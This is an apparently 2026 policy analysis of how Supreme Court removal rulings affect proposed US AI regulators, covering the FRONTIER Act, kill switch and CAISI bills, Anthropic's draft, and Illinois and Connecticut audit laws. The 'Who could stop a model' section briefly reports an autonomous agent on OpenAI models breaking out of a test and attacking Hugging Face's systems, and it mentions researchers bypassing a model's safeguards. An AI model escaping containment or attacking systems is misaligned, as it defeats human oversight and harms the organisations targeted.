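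Sotomayor pointed out that other safeguards are much weaker without removal protection. A law can limit each party to three of five seats, but a president can fire everyone from the other party and leave their seats empty. The FTC had only two members when the Court ruled. A president could fire enough members to leave a board with only its chair.

### What follows for an AI regulator

Roberts considered the FTC an executive agency because it writes binding rules, investigates companies and judges violations itself, and sues in federal court. The hypothetical Frontier Model Board, which tests models and blocks those that fail, would exercise executive power even if it never went to court.

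If Congress protected the Board's members from removal anyway, a court would probably strike out that clause and leave the rest of the statute in force, as the Supreme Court did in earlier removal cases. The president would then control a board whose powers Congress had granted on the assumption that it would be independent. Congress could instead provide that the Board's powers end if a court strikes out the protection, but supporters of testing would then risk losing the whole Board in a lawsuit.

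The ruling also affects agencies that already matter to AI. Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) lists the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which Energy Secretary Wright had pressed to take control of large grid connections, among the affected agencies. Sotomayor's list also includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Members of either commission can no longer count on keeping their jobs if they resist a president who wants data centers powered faster or slower.

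A body that only measures AI models and publishes the results has a better chance of keeping its independence. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", and he contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress could therefore put an AI measurement office in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), under a director whom the president couldn't fire.

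Such an office would first have to obtain the models. Congress can subpoena information it needs for legislation, but an office that fined companies for refusing would probably be exercising executive power.

The office's test results also couldn't safely have automatic legal effects. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court considered a law that had GAO's head calculate federal spending cuts that the president then had to carry out. The justices held that this was executive work, which Congress couldn't give to an official it could remove. A law that banned any model scoring above some level on the office's tests would invite the same objection. The office would be safest if its reports weren't binding, leaving Congress or an executive agency to act on them.

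CAISI, the existing testing center, is in a different position because it is part of the Commerce Department. *Slaughter* concerned the heads of agencies, and an 1886 precedent still lets Congress protect lower officials from removal if a department head appoints them. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) warns that the ruling "opens the door" to arguments that the president's removal power also covers such officials, and even ordinary civil servants. Sotomayor saw little in the majority's reasoning that would limit it to agency heads, since Roberts approvingly quoted James Madison on a chain of dependence that runs down to "the lowest officers".

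Even a secure job would give the center's director only limited protection. In June 2026, officials didn't have to fire anyone when they told the center to pause its public reports.

| What an AI body does | Can Congress protect its leaders from dismissal? |
|---|---|
| Writes binding rules for developers | No |
| Investigates developers and penalizes them | No |
| Tests models and reports to Congress | Probably |
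| Runs tests that automatically block a release | Probably not |
| Tests models inside an executive department | Unsettled; for lower officials an old precedent allows it |
| Only hears developers' appeals, as a specialized court | Left open |

The last row reflects that Roberts declined to decide whether Congress may protect the judges of bodies such as the Tax Court from removal. A tribunal with that protection might at least stop a president from using an AI regulator against a company, though it couldn't make an unwilling regulator test anything.

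### The exception for the Federal Reserve

Trump tried to fire Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in August 2025, five days after another official publicly accused her of mortgage fraud, which she denies. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". Cook's term runs to 2038.

Roberts held that courts can review a president's reasons for firing a Federal Reserve governor. He also held that "cause" sets a substantial threshold, which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Before being fired, a governor must get an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. Trump's social media post that "Cook must resign, now!!!" did not meet those requirements. The Court did not decide whether mortgage fraud before Cook took office, if proved, would be cause.

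The government hadn't challenged the Federal Reserve's removal protection, but Roberts upheld it, mainly because of history. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 and kept both largely out of the president's control. Private shareholders chose 20 of the second bank's 25 directors. The founders feared that even a suspicion of political meddling would destroy confidence in the currency, and Roberts treated the Federal Reserve as part of that tradition. Kavanaugh added that leaving the protection's validity unsettled could cause turmoil in the world economy.

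Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the early banks were corporations with no power to regulate anyone, whereas the Federal Reserve's board is a federal agency that regulates much of the banking system. His objection is hard to answer, because an agency that can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, as the Federal Reserve can, looks executive by the test in *Slaughter*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The Court probably made the exception as much out of fear of a financial crisis as because of the banks of 1791 and 1816.

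The Supreme Court also left Trump free to try again to remove Lisa Cook, and he did. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026) reported on October 9 that he had set up a committee to investigate her, with a hearing at the White House. Her lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased" (Rugaber, 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*). In November she declined to appear before it, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Even this unusually strong protection mainly gives an official time, a stated reason and a judge to appeal to.

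### An AI board modeled on the Federal Reserve

The policy argument for copying the Federal Reserve is good. A president facing an election gains from low interest rates now, while the inflation they cause tends to come later. AI can create a similar temptation. A president might want to skip tests to get an impressive model on the market before an election, or for fear of losing a lead over China, even though the harm might not appear for years. Jackson makes the general point in her *Cook* concurrence that long-term goals suffer when the officials responsible for them depend on politicians who want quick results.

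The legal argument is much weaker. No founding-era institution did anything like testing AI models, and resembling the Federal Reserve in purpose isn't enough after *Slaughter*. Congress probably can't get around this by giving the job to the Federal Reserve. Roberts wrote in a footnote that the ruling does not suggest that Congress could give it new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". The Fed could presumably still examine how banks use AI when supervising them, but licensing frontier models would be far outside its traditional work.

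The Court didn't explain how close a historical parallel has to be, so someone may still find one for a narrower AI body. Sotomayor asked whether any agency that influences monetary policy qualifies, and whether it matters that the early banks were partly private.

The comparison with the Federal Reserve also fails in practice because an AI regulator's success is harder to see. Anyone can check the monthly inflation figures and judge whether the Federal Reserve is doing its job. A regulator that prevents an AI disaster has no comparable evidence of success, and its critics can say that no disaster was coming. An independent AI board is therefore easier to trust with a narrow task that outsiders can check than with broad discretion.

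### What removal protection achieved before 2026

The political scientist David Lewis collected the best-known data on how long federal agencies last. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), he found that 62 percent of the agencies created between 1946 and 1997 no longer existed by 1997. Agencies were more likely to be terminated when their political opponents gained power. He later found that agencies more insulated from the president tended to last longer.

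Lewis's results can't show how much of the difference came from limits on firing, because his definition of insulation also covers features such as a place outside the cabinet departments, fixed terms and seats for both parties. Congress may also insulate the agencies it cares about most, which might have lasted anyway. An agency can survive without doing its job. For example, the vaccine committee still exists but can't meet.

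Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers studied the results of central bank independence in 16 industrial countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged 3.0 percent in West Germany and 3.2 percent in Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and 7.6 percent in New Zealand and 8.5 percent in Spain, where the banks had little independence. The countries with independent banks did not grow more slowly.

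Another explanation, from the economist Adam Posen, is that countries with strong opposition to inflation both keep it low and give their central banks independence. Laws also matter less where politicians ignore them. In a 1992 study, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that legal independence did not predict inflation in developing countries, but that frequent changes of central bank governor did.

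The Federal Reserve's history shows that a president can influence an official without firing anyone. President Nixon pressed its chair, Arthur Burns, for looser monetary policy before the 1972 election, even though Burns was protected from removal. The economist Thomas Drechsel estimates that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's raises prices by around 7 percent over the following decade.

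Removal protection therefore probably helped, most clearly where an agency had a single measurable goal and politicians mostly respected its independence. The effect of removal protection is much less certain for a regulator with many competing goals, the kind that most AI proposals describe.

### How much the ruling changes

MacCarthy thinks *Slaughter* was wrong but changes little. Presidents could already choose which commissioner chaired an agency, and the chair sets its priorities. Under President Reagan, the Federal Communications Commission repealed a rule requiring balanced news coverage. Under President Obama, it required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, and under President Trump, it dropped that requirement. These reversals happened while people believed the commissioners were protected from removal. The Food and Drug Administration has never had that protection,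 yet its scientists still decide most questions about drugs because politicians have usually left them alone.

Others expect much larger effects. *The End of the Independent Agency*, from the law firm Sidley, calls the ruling one of the most consequential in administrative law in nearly a century. Arnold & Porter's *The End of For-Cause Removal* (2026) predicts "dramatic implications" for a broad range of agencies. Law firms have some interest in telling clients that the law has changed, but observers with less at stake also expect bigger policy swings between administrations. In The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion*, Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, welcomes the chance to make independent agencies analyze costs and benefits more carefully. But she worries that policy will become more volatile.

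MacCarthy seems right about an agency's general direction. Trump named a new FTC chair on his first day, and the previous chair resigned within weeks, as is customary. Trump would have had a majority on the commission as soon as the Senate confirmed her replacement, without firing anyone.

He is less convincing about decisions on particular companies. A commissioner with removal protection could read the confidential file, vote against the White House and publish a dissent. A president can now fire that commissioner before the vote. This loss matters especially in AI, because if officials softened an unpublished report on a favored company's model, a board member from the other party might be the only person with both the evidence and a reason to object.

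MacCarthy would still give a new technology regulator several members from both parties, partly because a president who fired too many would leave it without a quorum, the minimum number needed to act. The risk of losing a quorum would deter a president who wanted the agency to act, but usually not one who wanted AI companies left alone.

Removal protection also mattered more where terms were long. The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve 14-year terms, one of which expires every two years. If nobody left early, a president would fill two seats in a first term and wouldn't appoint a majority until the last year of a second term. An AI board with the same terms and removal protection could once have kept a majority appointed by earlier presidents through most of a hostile two-term presidency. Congress can still write 14-year terms into a law on AI, but if the board regulates companies,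 the president could now remove its members without cause before their terms end.

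## Bills for a federal AI regulator

Congress can no longer stop a president from firing the people who run a regulator, so it needs other ways to keep an AI regulator working under a president who opposes it. Several 2026 proposals would create such a regulator or give an existing department new power over frontier models. The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed of these, is a House bill that gives useful roles to people outside the federal executive but does little to restrain the official who would be in charge.

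### Four kinds of fidelity structure

Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs, who described in 2021 how presidents weaken agencies from within, have since joined Brian Feinstein to look for remedies. Their article "Faithful Agencies" (2026) concerns what they call fidelity structures, meaning features other than removal protection that keep an agency to its statute. They found scores of them in federal law and sorted them into four kinds, according to the abstract in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*. Existing statutes contain examples of each, though none is foolproof:

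- Financing arrangements can give an agency money outside the yearly budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, up to a cap. But the bureau's director decides how much to request, and in February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed nothing for the next quarter.
- Personnel rules limit who may run or staff an agency. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to know emergency management and have at least five years of executive experience. In 2025 the Trump administration ran the agency through temporary heads, one of whom had no background in disaster response.
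- Internal architecture includes offices inside an agency that have their own duties or reporting lines. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who works inside the Internal Revenue Service, sends Congress reports that neither the tax agency nor the Treasury may review first. The Treasury secretary still chooses the advocate.
- External linkages give outsiders a part in an agency's work. The energy secretary must accept or reject in writing each recommendation from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but can reject all of them.

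Feinstein and colleagues suggest that Congress combine such features. The consumer bureau shows why, since separate funding doesn't help much if the agency's head refuses to take it. Congress could have also set a minimum budget for the bureau, or let states sue if the director asked for too little.

A comparison of every executive department and nine major independent agencies shows that Congress has tended to give fewer of these features to agencies whose leaders traditionally had removal protection. Legislators probably thought removal protection was strong enough to make the others unnecessary. Now that the Supreme Court has taken it away, some of the agencies considered most independent may be among the easiest for a president to redirect. If Congress modeled an AI regulator on the Federal Trade Commission, the regulator would have the same weakness.

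The article also makes a constitutional argument. The Constitution requires the president to "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed, and past Congresses passed most of those laws. Feinstein and colleagues conclude that an earlier Congress may properly constrain today's president, especially when members of Congress from the president's party are reluctant to do so. A defender of presidential control could reply that a statute often leaves choices open, and that a new president should be free to make them differently. This reply is fair only where the statute uses "may" rather than "shall".

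Fidelity structures also can't improve the statute they protect. If Congress passes a weak AI law, they will help keep the regulator faithful to it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a longer draft they released in June, the Great American AI Act, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes.

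The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same number as in Biden's order. Its duties grow with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
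| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also hire a licensed independent verification organization for continuing assessment |

Almost everything in the system set up by the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) depends on one official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions, which adds only that the under secretary "shall be appointed by the Secretary". The Commerce Department's other under secretaries need Senate confirmation.

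The under secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing the verification organizations, and criteria for when a change to a model requires a new report. The same official would grant and revoke licenses, receive incident reports, and see the parts of safety documents that companies withhold from the public. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, calls this rulemaking authority "narrow". It covers only catastrophic risk, but the under secretary would decide what most of the duties require.

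The standard for very large developers leaves room for an under secretary to influence which models pass. Developers' safety measures must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. At 6 percent, the expected damage would be $60 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can yet measure such chances well enough to tell 1 percent from 6 percent, and an under secretary could license verifiers whose methods tend to produce the lower number.

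Of the four kinds of fidelity structure, the bill is weakest on financing. It contains no appropriation for the under secretary's office, and the fees it authorizes may cover only the cost of registering large developers. It has no personnel rules on the under secretary's expertise, term or past employment, and it grants no special authority to hire technical staff. Its internal architecture is also weak, because the bill never formally establishes an office. It provides for expert panels to advise on licenses, but the under secretary would write the procedures for forming them.

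The June draft was stronger in these respects. It would have written CAISI, the existing testing center, into law with a director appointed by the Commerce secretary, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. It also authorized $100 million a year for the center and let it pay experts above the normal federal scale. The July bill does not mention the center, so the new under secretary might have to recruit a second team of AI testers, who are scarce, while the first works elsewhere in the same department.

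The bill does much better on external linkages, giving oversight roles to people a president can't fire. Auditors and verifiers would see evidence that the government doesn't control, and large developers would have to publish redacted versions of their reports. The Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry. State attorneys general could receive incident reports and sue companies for penalties of up to $1 million a day per violation.

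### A hostile first year

If the bill becomes law, a Commerce secretary who thinks catastrophic risk is a myth could choose an under secretary who agrees. That under secretary could weaken the law most by licensing no verification organizations. Very large developers don't have to hire a verifier until a year after the under secretary first licenses one with capacity to take the work. Without such a license, the duty never begins, and these developers can legally operate without a verifier.

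The appointee could also decline to set up the channel through which companies must report safety incidents. The bill requires one within 180 days, and courts can order an agency to do what Congress requires. But a lawsuit might easily take the rest of the year, and a reluctant agency could then comply by issuing a form that collects very little information.

The under secretary might be able to keep state attorneys general out of the system by not writing regulations. The bill lets attorneys general opt in "pursuant to" the under secretary's regulations, but it doesn't require the under secretary to write any. A state could argue that its right to opt in doesn't depend on those regulations, and might win.

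Even then, the US attorney general could block state lawsuits. If the federal government sues a company over the same violations, a state can't start its own case, and any existing state case has to pause. An attorney general friendly to the company could therefore protect it by filing a case and settling for a small sum. The states could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits.

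Over a longer period, the appointee could remove companies from the law altogether by raising the computation, revenue and spending thresholds, which the bill allows the under secretary to raise but not lower. A large increase would need public notice and comment, and could not take effect until 180 days later. Opponents could challenge it in court, because the bill requires thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. Even so, a determined appointee might just manage it within a year.

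An under secretary who believed in the law, by contrast, could not lower the threshold to keep up with more efficient training, despite being supposed to take such advances into account. If developers learned each year to build equally capable models with a third of the computation needed the year before, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ (10²⁶ ÷ 27) after three years and would fall outside the law. Congress may have wanted to stop regulators from reaching small companies, but the revenue and spending tests would largely do that anyway.

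Large developers would have some duties even if a hostile under secretary wrote no rules. Within a year of enactment, they would have to hire an auditor and publish a safety framework covering the items listed in the statute. Those duties are the bill's best protection against capture by opponents. But federal enforcement would still depend on the attorney general, another presidential appointee, and the bill would bar states from passing their own laws on the same subjects.

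An under secretary with a grudge against one company could order extra assessments of it at any time, after finding them necessary. The under secretary could also threaten to revoke the license of a verifier who kept approving the company's models, though revocation requires specific findings.

Congress has dealt with reluctant regulators before by deciding what happens if they do nothing. In 1984 it set deadlines for the Environmental Protection Agency to write treatment standards for hazardous wastes. If the agency missed the final deadline, companies could no longer dispose of the untreated waste on land, which gave industry a reason to want the rules written.

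An AI law could similarly require very large developers to hire an evaluator of their choice that meets the statute's criteria if the government has licensed none within a year. This would be safer than banning new models until an evaluator is licensed, because a president could use such a ban to stop the whole industry, or threaten to do so to extract concessions.

### The November revisions

Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Her revisions would give the regulator a Senate-confirmed head and the power to issue corrective orders.

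Senate confirmation would let senators ask a nominee at a public hearing whether he or she intended to license any verifiers. It would also make the post subject to the federal limits on how long an acting official may serve, which don't apply to CAISI's director. But it wouldn't stop a president whose party controlled the Senate, and a slow confirmation could use up much of the 180 days for writing rules.

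Requiring confirmation would also probably put the official outside the 1886 precedent on protecting lower officials from dismissal, because the president would make the appointment. The July bill doesn't use that protection, though, and courts might not allow it for an official who writes binding rules. Confirmation is probably still the better choice, because it would certainly apply to the first appointee.

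Corrective orders would give the regulator an option between fining a company and shutting down its model. In the July version, a verifier can recommend changes, but the under secretary has no clear power to order them. For example, a regulator that could require better security for a model's weights would have less reason to declare an emergency. A hostile appointee could leave the power unused or use it on only one company, so the final text should require written reasons that outsiders can compare across companies.

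Safety groups want the government to do more than supervise companies' own plans. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its cosigners asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They argued that companies can't be trusted to write the rules for their own products. That is a reasonable objection to frameworks written by developers, but the government could also set very low standards. Congress could reduce this danger by putting a few minimum requirements in the statute and letting the regulator add to them.

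### Putting CAISI into law

Obernolte also sponsors a simpler bill that would write CAISI into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, twice the center's 2026 maximum, as Roll Call reported.

Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody knew how much the center would need. The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" the center may employ, and Obernolte proposed lifting that cap but withdrew the proposal too. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money and promised to work on the figure before the bill went further.

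With $20 million, the center would have about a quarter of the British institute's budget, and with $100 million it would have slightly more than the institute. But authorization only permits Congress to spend the money. A later Congress could appropriate less, or nothing, without changing the law.

The cap on experts could be a bigger problem than the money. It would let a hostile director say that the center was fully staffed while the number of models it had to test kept growing. But removing the cap wouldn't make a director hire anyone.

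This bill's main benefit is that a Commerce secretary could no longer abolish the center with a memo. Opponents would have to weaken it from within, and a hostile director could probably do much of that in a year. But a statute with firm duties would give the center's defenders grounds to sue, as the antipoverty agency's defenders had in 1973.

Combining the two bills, as the June draft partly did, would be an improvement, because CAISI has experienced testers but no power over developers, and the FRONTIER Act's under secretary would have that power but no staff or budget. However, a single hostile appointee could then do more damage, so the combined body would need a guaranteed minimum of testing and a duty to publish the results.

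### Who could stop a model

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, dangerous conduct without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

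The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a "preliminary determination", without completing a technical assessment. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the secretary decided there was no time. A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons.

The same day Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced one that would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Days earlier, Hugging Face, an AI company, had announced that an autonomous agent had attacked its systems. The agent turned out to be running on OpenAI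 models that had broken out of a test.

A third approach is a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October. The bill would let the government block a model only after convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk ("Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash," The Next Web, October 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Kill switch bill | Anthropic's draft |
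|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop a model | Commerce secretary | Department of Homeland Security | A court, at the government's request |
| On what showing | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary determination is enough at first | Certain emergencies, including loss of control; a cybersecurity agency in the department defines which incidents count | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| For how long | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time, renewable | No limit reported | No limit reported |
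| Who reviews it | The secretary first; a federal court in Washington only after a final order | No special procedure reported | The court decides before the model stops |
| Penalty for disobeying | Up to $10 million a day; prison for willful violations | Up to $20 million a day | None reported |

The FRONTIER Act's time limits are less protective than they look. Suppose the secretary issues a provisional order on March 1. The company has until March 11 to request a hearing, which an official chosen by the secretary may conduct. The secretary then has 30 days from the request to decide. The provisional order could last until April 15. A final order issued that day would run to July 14, and the secretary could renew it repeatedly, as long as the facts supported a new finding each time.

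No court could hear an ordinary challenge until the secretary issued a final order. If the secretary let the provisional order lapse on April 15 without issuing one, the company might never have its challenge heard, even though it would have lost its model for two and a half times as long as Anthropic did in June. The secretary couldn't repeat the order on the same facts, but could issue another when the company released a different model. The secretary wouldn't have to publish a provisional order, but certain committees of Congress would get a copy within three days.

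The bill makes an exception for claims that the section itself, or the secretary's structure or authority under the act, is unconstitutional. It isn't clear that this would cover a claim that the secretary had used a valid law to punish a company for its speech. Anthropic won its case against the Pentagon in San Francisco partly on that argument.

The sponsors rightly try to stop officials from improvising. Their emergency procedure would be the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If this had been law in June 2026, it might have applied to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. But the procedure would cover only restrictions the government justifies by that risk. A secretary could instead cite concerns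 about foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick's letter partly did, and continue to use export controls. The Pentagon could also still call a company a supply chain risk.

Anthropic's approach gives companies more protection against a vindictive official, which Anthropic has obvious reasons to want. It is riskier in a real emergency because, although a federal judge can issue a temporary order within hours, government lawyers might need days to assemble evidence about a model that few people understand. A sensible compromise would let the secretary stop a model immediately but require a court's approval to keep it stopped for more than about 14 days, the usual limit on a temporary restraining order issued without hearing the other side.

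None of these limits would make an unwilling secretary act. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary would only have to consider issuing an order. Under the kill switch bill, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered, so a hostile agency head could write a definition that almost no model met. The requirement to have a working switch would be more durable, since a company that had built one could still use it without an order.

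On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which includes an emergency power with a similar purpose. It would allow the government to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would also require outside checks on developers and let states adopt stronger protections. If Congress kept the provision on states, their laws would limit the damage from a captured federal regulator.

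### A department of AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed a department of AI. A department would have more standing in Washington than an under secretary's office. It would usually have its own budget, an inspector general and a Senate-confirmed secretary, and only Congress could abolish it.

That last protection can be weak. President Trump couldn't close the Department of Education without Congress, but in 2025 his administration cut its staff by about half, and the Supreme Court let the layoffs go ahead while a lawsuit against them continued. A hostile secretary of AI could try the same in the first year.

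A department would also make it easier for the White House to control AI policy. At present, a president who wants to pressure an AI company has to work through officials in several departments who may disagree, as they did over model testing in May 2026. If one secretary controlled testing, licensing and emergency orders, the president would need only one loyal appointee. The department could act faster in a crisis and voters could more easily hold it responsible, but choosing a good secretary would matter much more.

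### The bills in December 2026

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

| Proposal | What a hostile appointee could do first | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | License no verification organizations | Introduced July 23 as H.R. 9925; revised text due |
| CAISI bill | Leave testing jobs empty | House Science Committee approved it June 25 |
| Kill switch bill | Define covered emergencies so narrowly that few qualify | Introduced July 23 |
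| SAFE AI Act | Leave the emergency power unused | Outline released November 19; text to follow |
| Anthropic's draft | Never ask a court to act | Not introduced; Anthropic promised to rewrite its wording on state laws |
| Department of AI | Lay off much of the staff | Proposal |

The FRONTIER Act has moved more slowly than its supporters hoped. Suhas Subramanyam was one of its five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). He wanted a committee to take it up in September. After the Hugging Face attack, he also wanted to add rules on keeping models contained (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

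The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then expires. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, but the bills will need President Trump's approval unless Congress overrides a veto. If he signs one in 2027, his administration will write the new system's first rules and choose the first person to run it.

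## Independent auditors of AI companies

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers are part of a broader proposal under which private organizations would test AI models, while the government would require developers to submit to testing and punish those that broke the rules. Supporters call a government-licensed tester an independent verification organization. A president could not appoint or fire its staff, which made the idea more attractive after the Supreme Court let presidents dismiss the heads of regulators. In 2026 Illinois and Connecticut passed laws that each try part of the proposal.

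### The Illinois and Connecticut laws

Illinois made audits compulsory when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026). The act passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, MeriTalk reports, and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The annual audits begin in January 2028.

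Connecticut's law, signed in May 2026, sets up a four-year pilot in which the state accredits auditors and companies can earn seals of approval, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program*. Companies choose whether to take part. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, gives the starting date as July 1, 2027.

Any such scheme must settle five questions, starting with who sets the standard. In Illinois, the developer sets its own by publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the developer must publish this framework and that the auditor checks whether the company followed it. A company that promises little can therefore pass easily. In Connecticut, the state sets the standards, according to Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes verification organizations. But the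 Connecticut General Assembly's analysis of the bill (2026) describes the pilot's purpose as compliance with state AI and data privacy laws, so its verifiers may spend little time on frontier models.

Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five organizations to audit AI companies. Illinois appears to have no licensing step. Its act instead lists qualifications for auditors, including proven expertise in frontier-model safety, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

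Under the Illinois law, the developer also chooses its own auditor. It must give the auditor everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of its published documents, though Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer may impose security and confidentiality rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That rule presumably doesn't stop the developer from paying for the audit, since the developer hires the auditor.

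DLA Piper (2026) explains that the Illinois auditor must report whether the developer complied and make recommendations. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, and to send them to the state attorney general and the emergency management agency. According to Greenberg Traurig, these officials receive the same redacted version as the public.

Finally, someone has to act on the report. An Illinois auditor can't fine anyone or stop a model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private citizens can't sue under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Even the higher penalty is less than 1 percent of the law's revenue threshold. In Connecticut, a company that fails presumably just goes without the seal. A policy institute at the University of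 Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend what to do next.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious scheme in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set targets, such as a maximum rate for a certain type of accident. It would license private regulators that could show their methods met those targets, and require AI companies to buy regulation from one of them. The private regulators would write the detailed requirements and compete to find cheaper or better ones. A regulator could lose its license if its clients missed the targets.

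Judging private regulators by their results could work well for common failures, but with rare disasters the government would learn too slowly whether a regulator was any good. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another's have a 1 in 1,000 chance. After ten years, the first would still have a clean record about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰), and the second about 99 percent. Officials would have to judge the two on their methods, which is the work they had hoped to delegate.

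### The case for insulation

Most arguments for private auditors have been that agencies take years to write rules and can't match AI companies' salaries. Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, adds that private auditors would be better insulated from presidential control. Officials direct an agency every day, but they would deal with a private auditor mainly when they granted or reviewed its license. Congress could also require a formal process before anyone ended the auditor's contract.

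Wilf-Townsend also thinks auditors could give the public an expert opinion that comes from neither the government nor the company. In the June dispute over Fable 5, for example, an auditor who already knew the model could have said how serious the reported weakness was.

People who want stricter regulation also have reason to like the idea. Wilf-Townsend expects that a few national champions may dominate AI, and that they and the White House will be tempted to trade favors. An auditor with a long contract would make such trades harder. But he doesn't think complete independence is possible or even desirable, and he warns that a badly designed private scheme could be worse than a well-designed agency.

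The Constitution also limits that independence. Courts have long held that a private body can't exercise government power unless a public agency supervises it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy program that a private company helps run, partly because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decisions. If an auditor's verdict automatically blocked a model, Congress would probably have to let an official overrule the auditor, and the president could fire that official.

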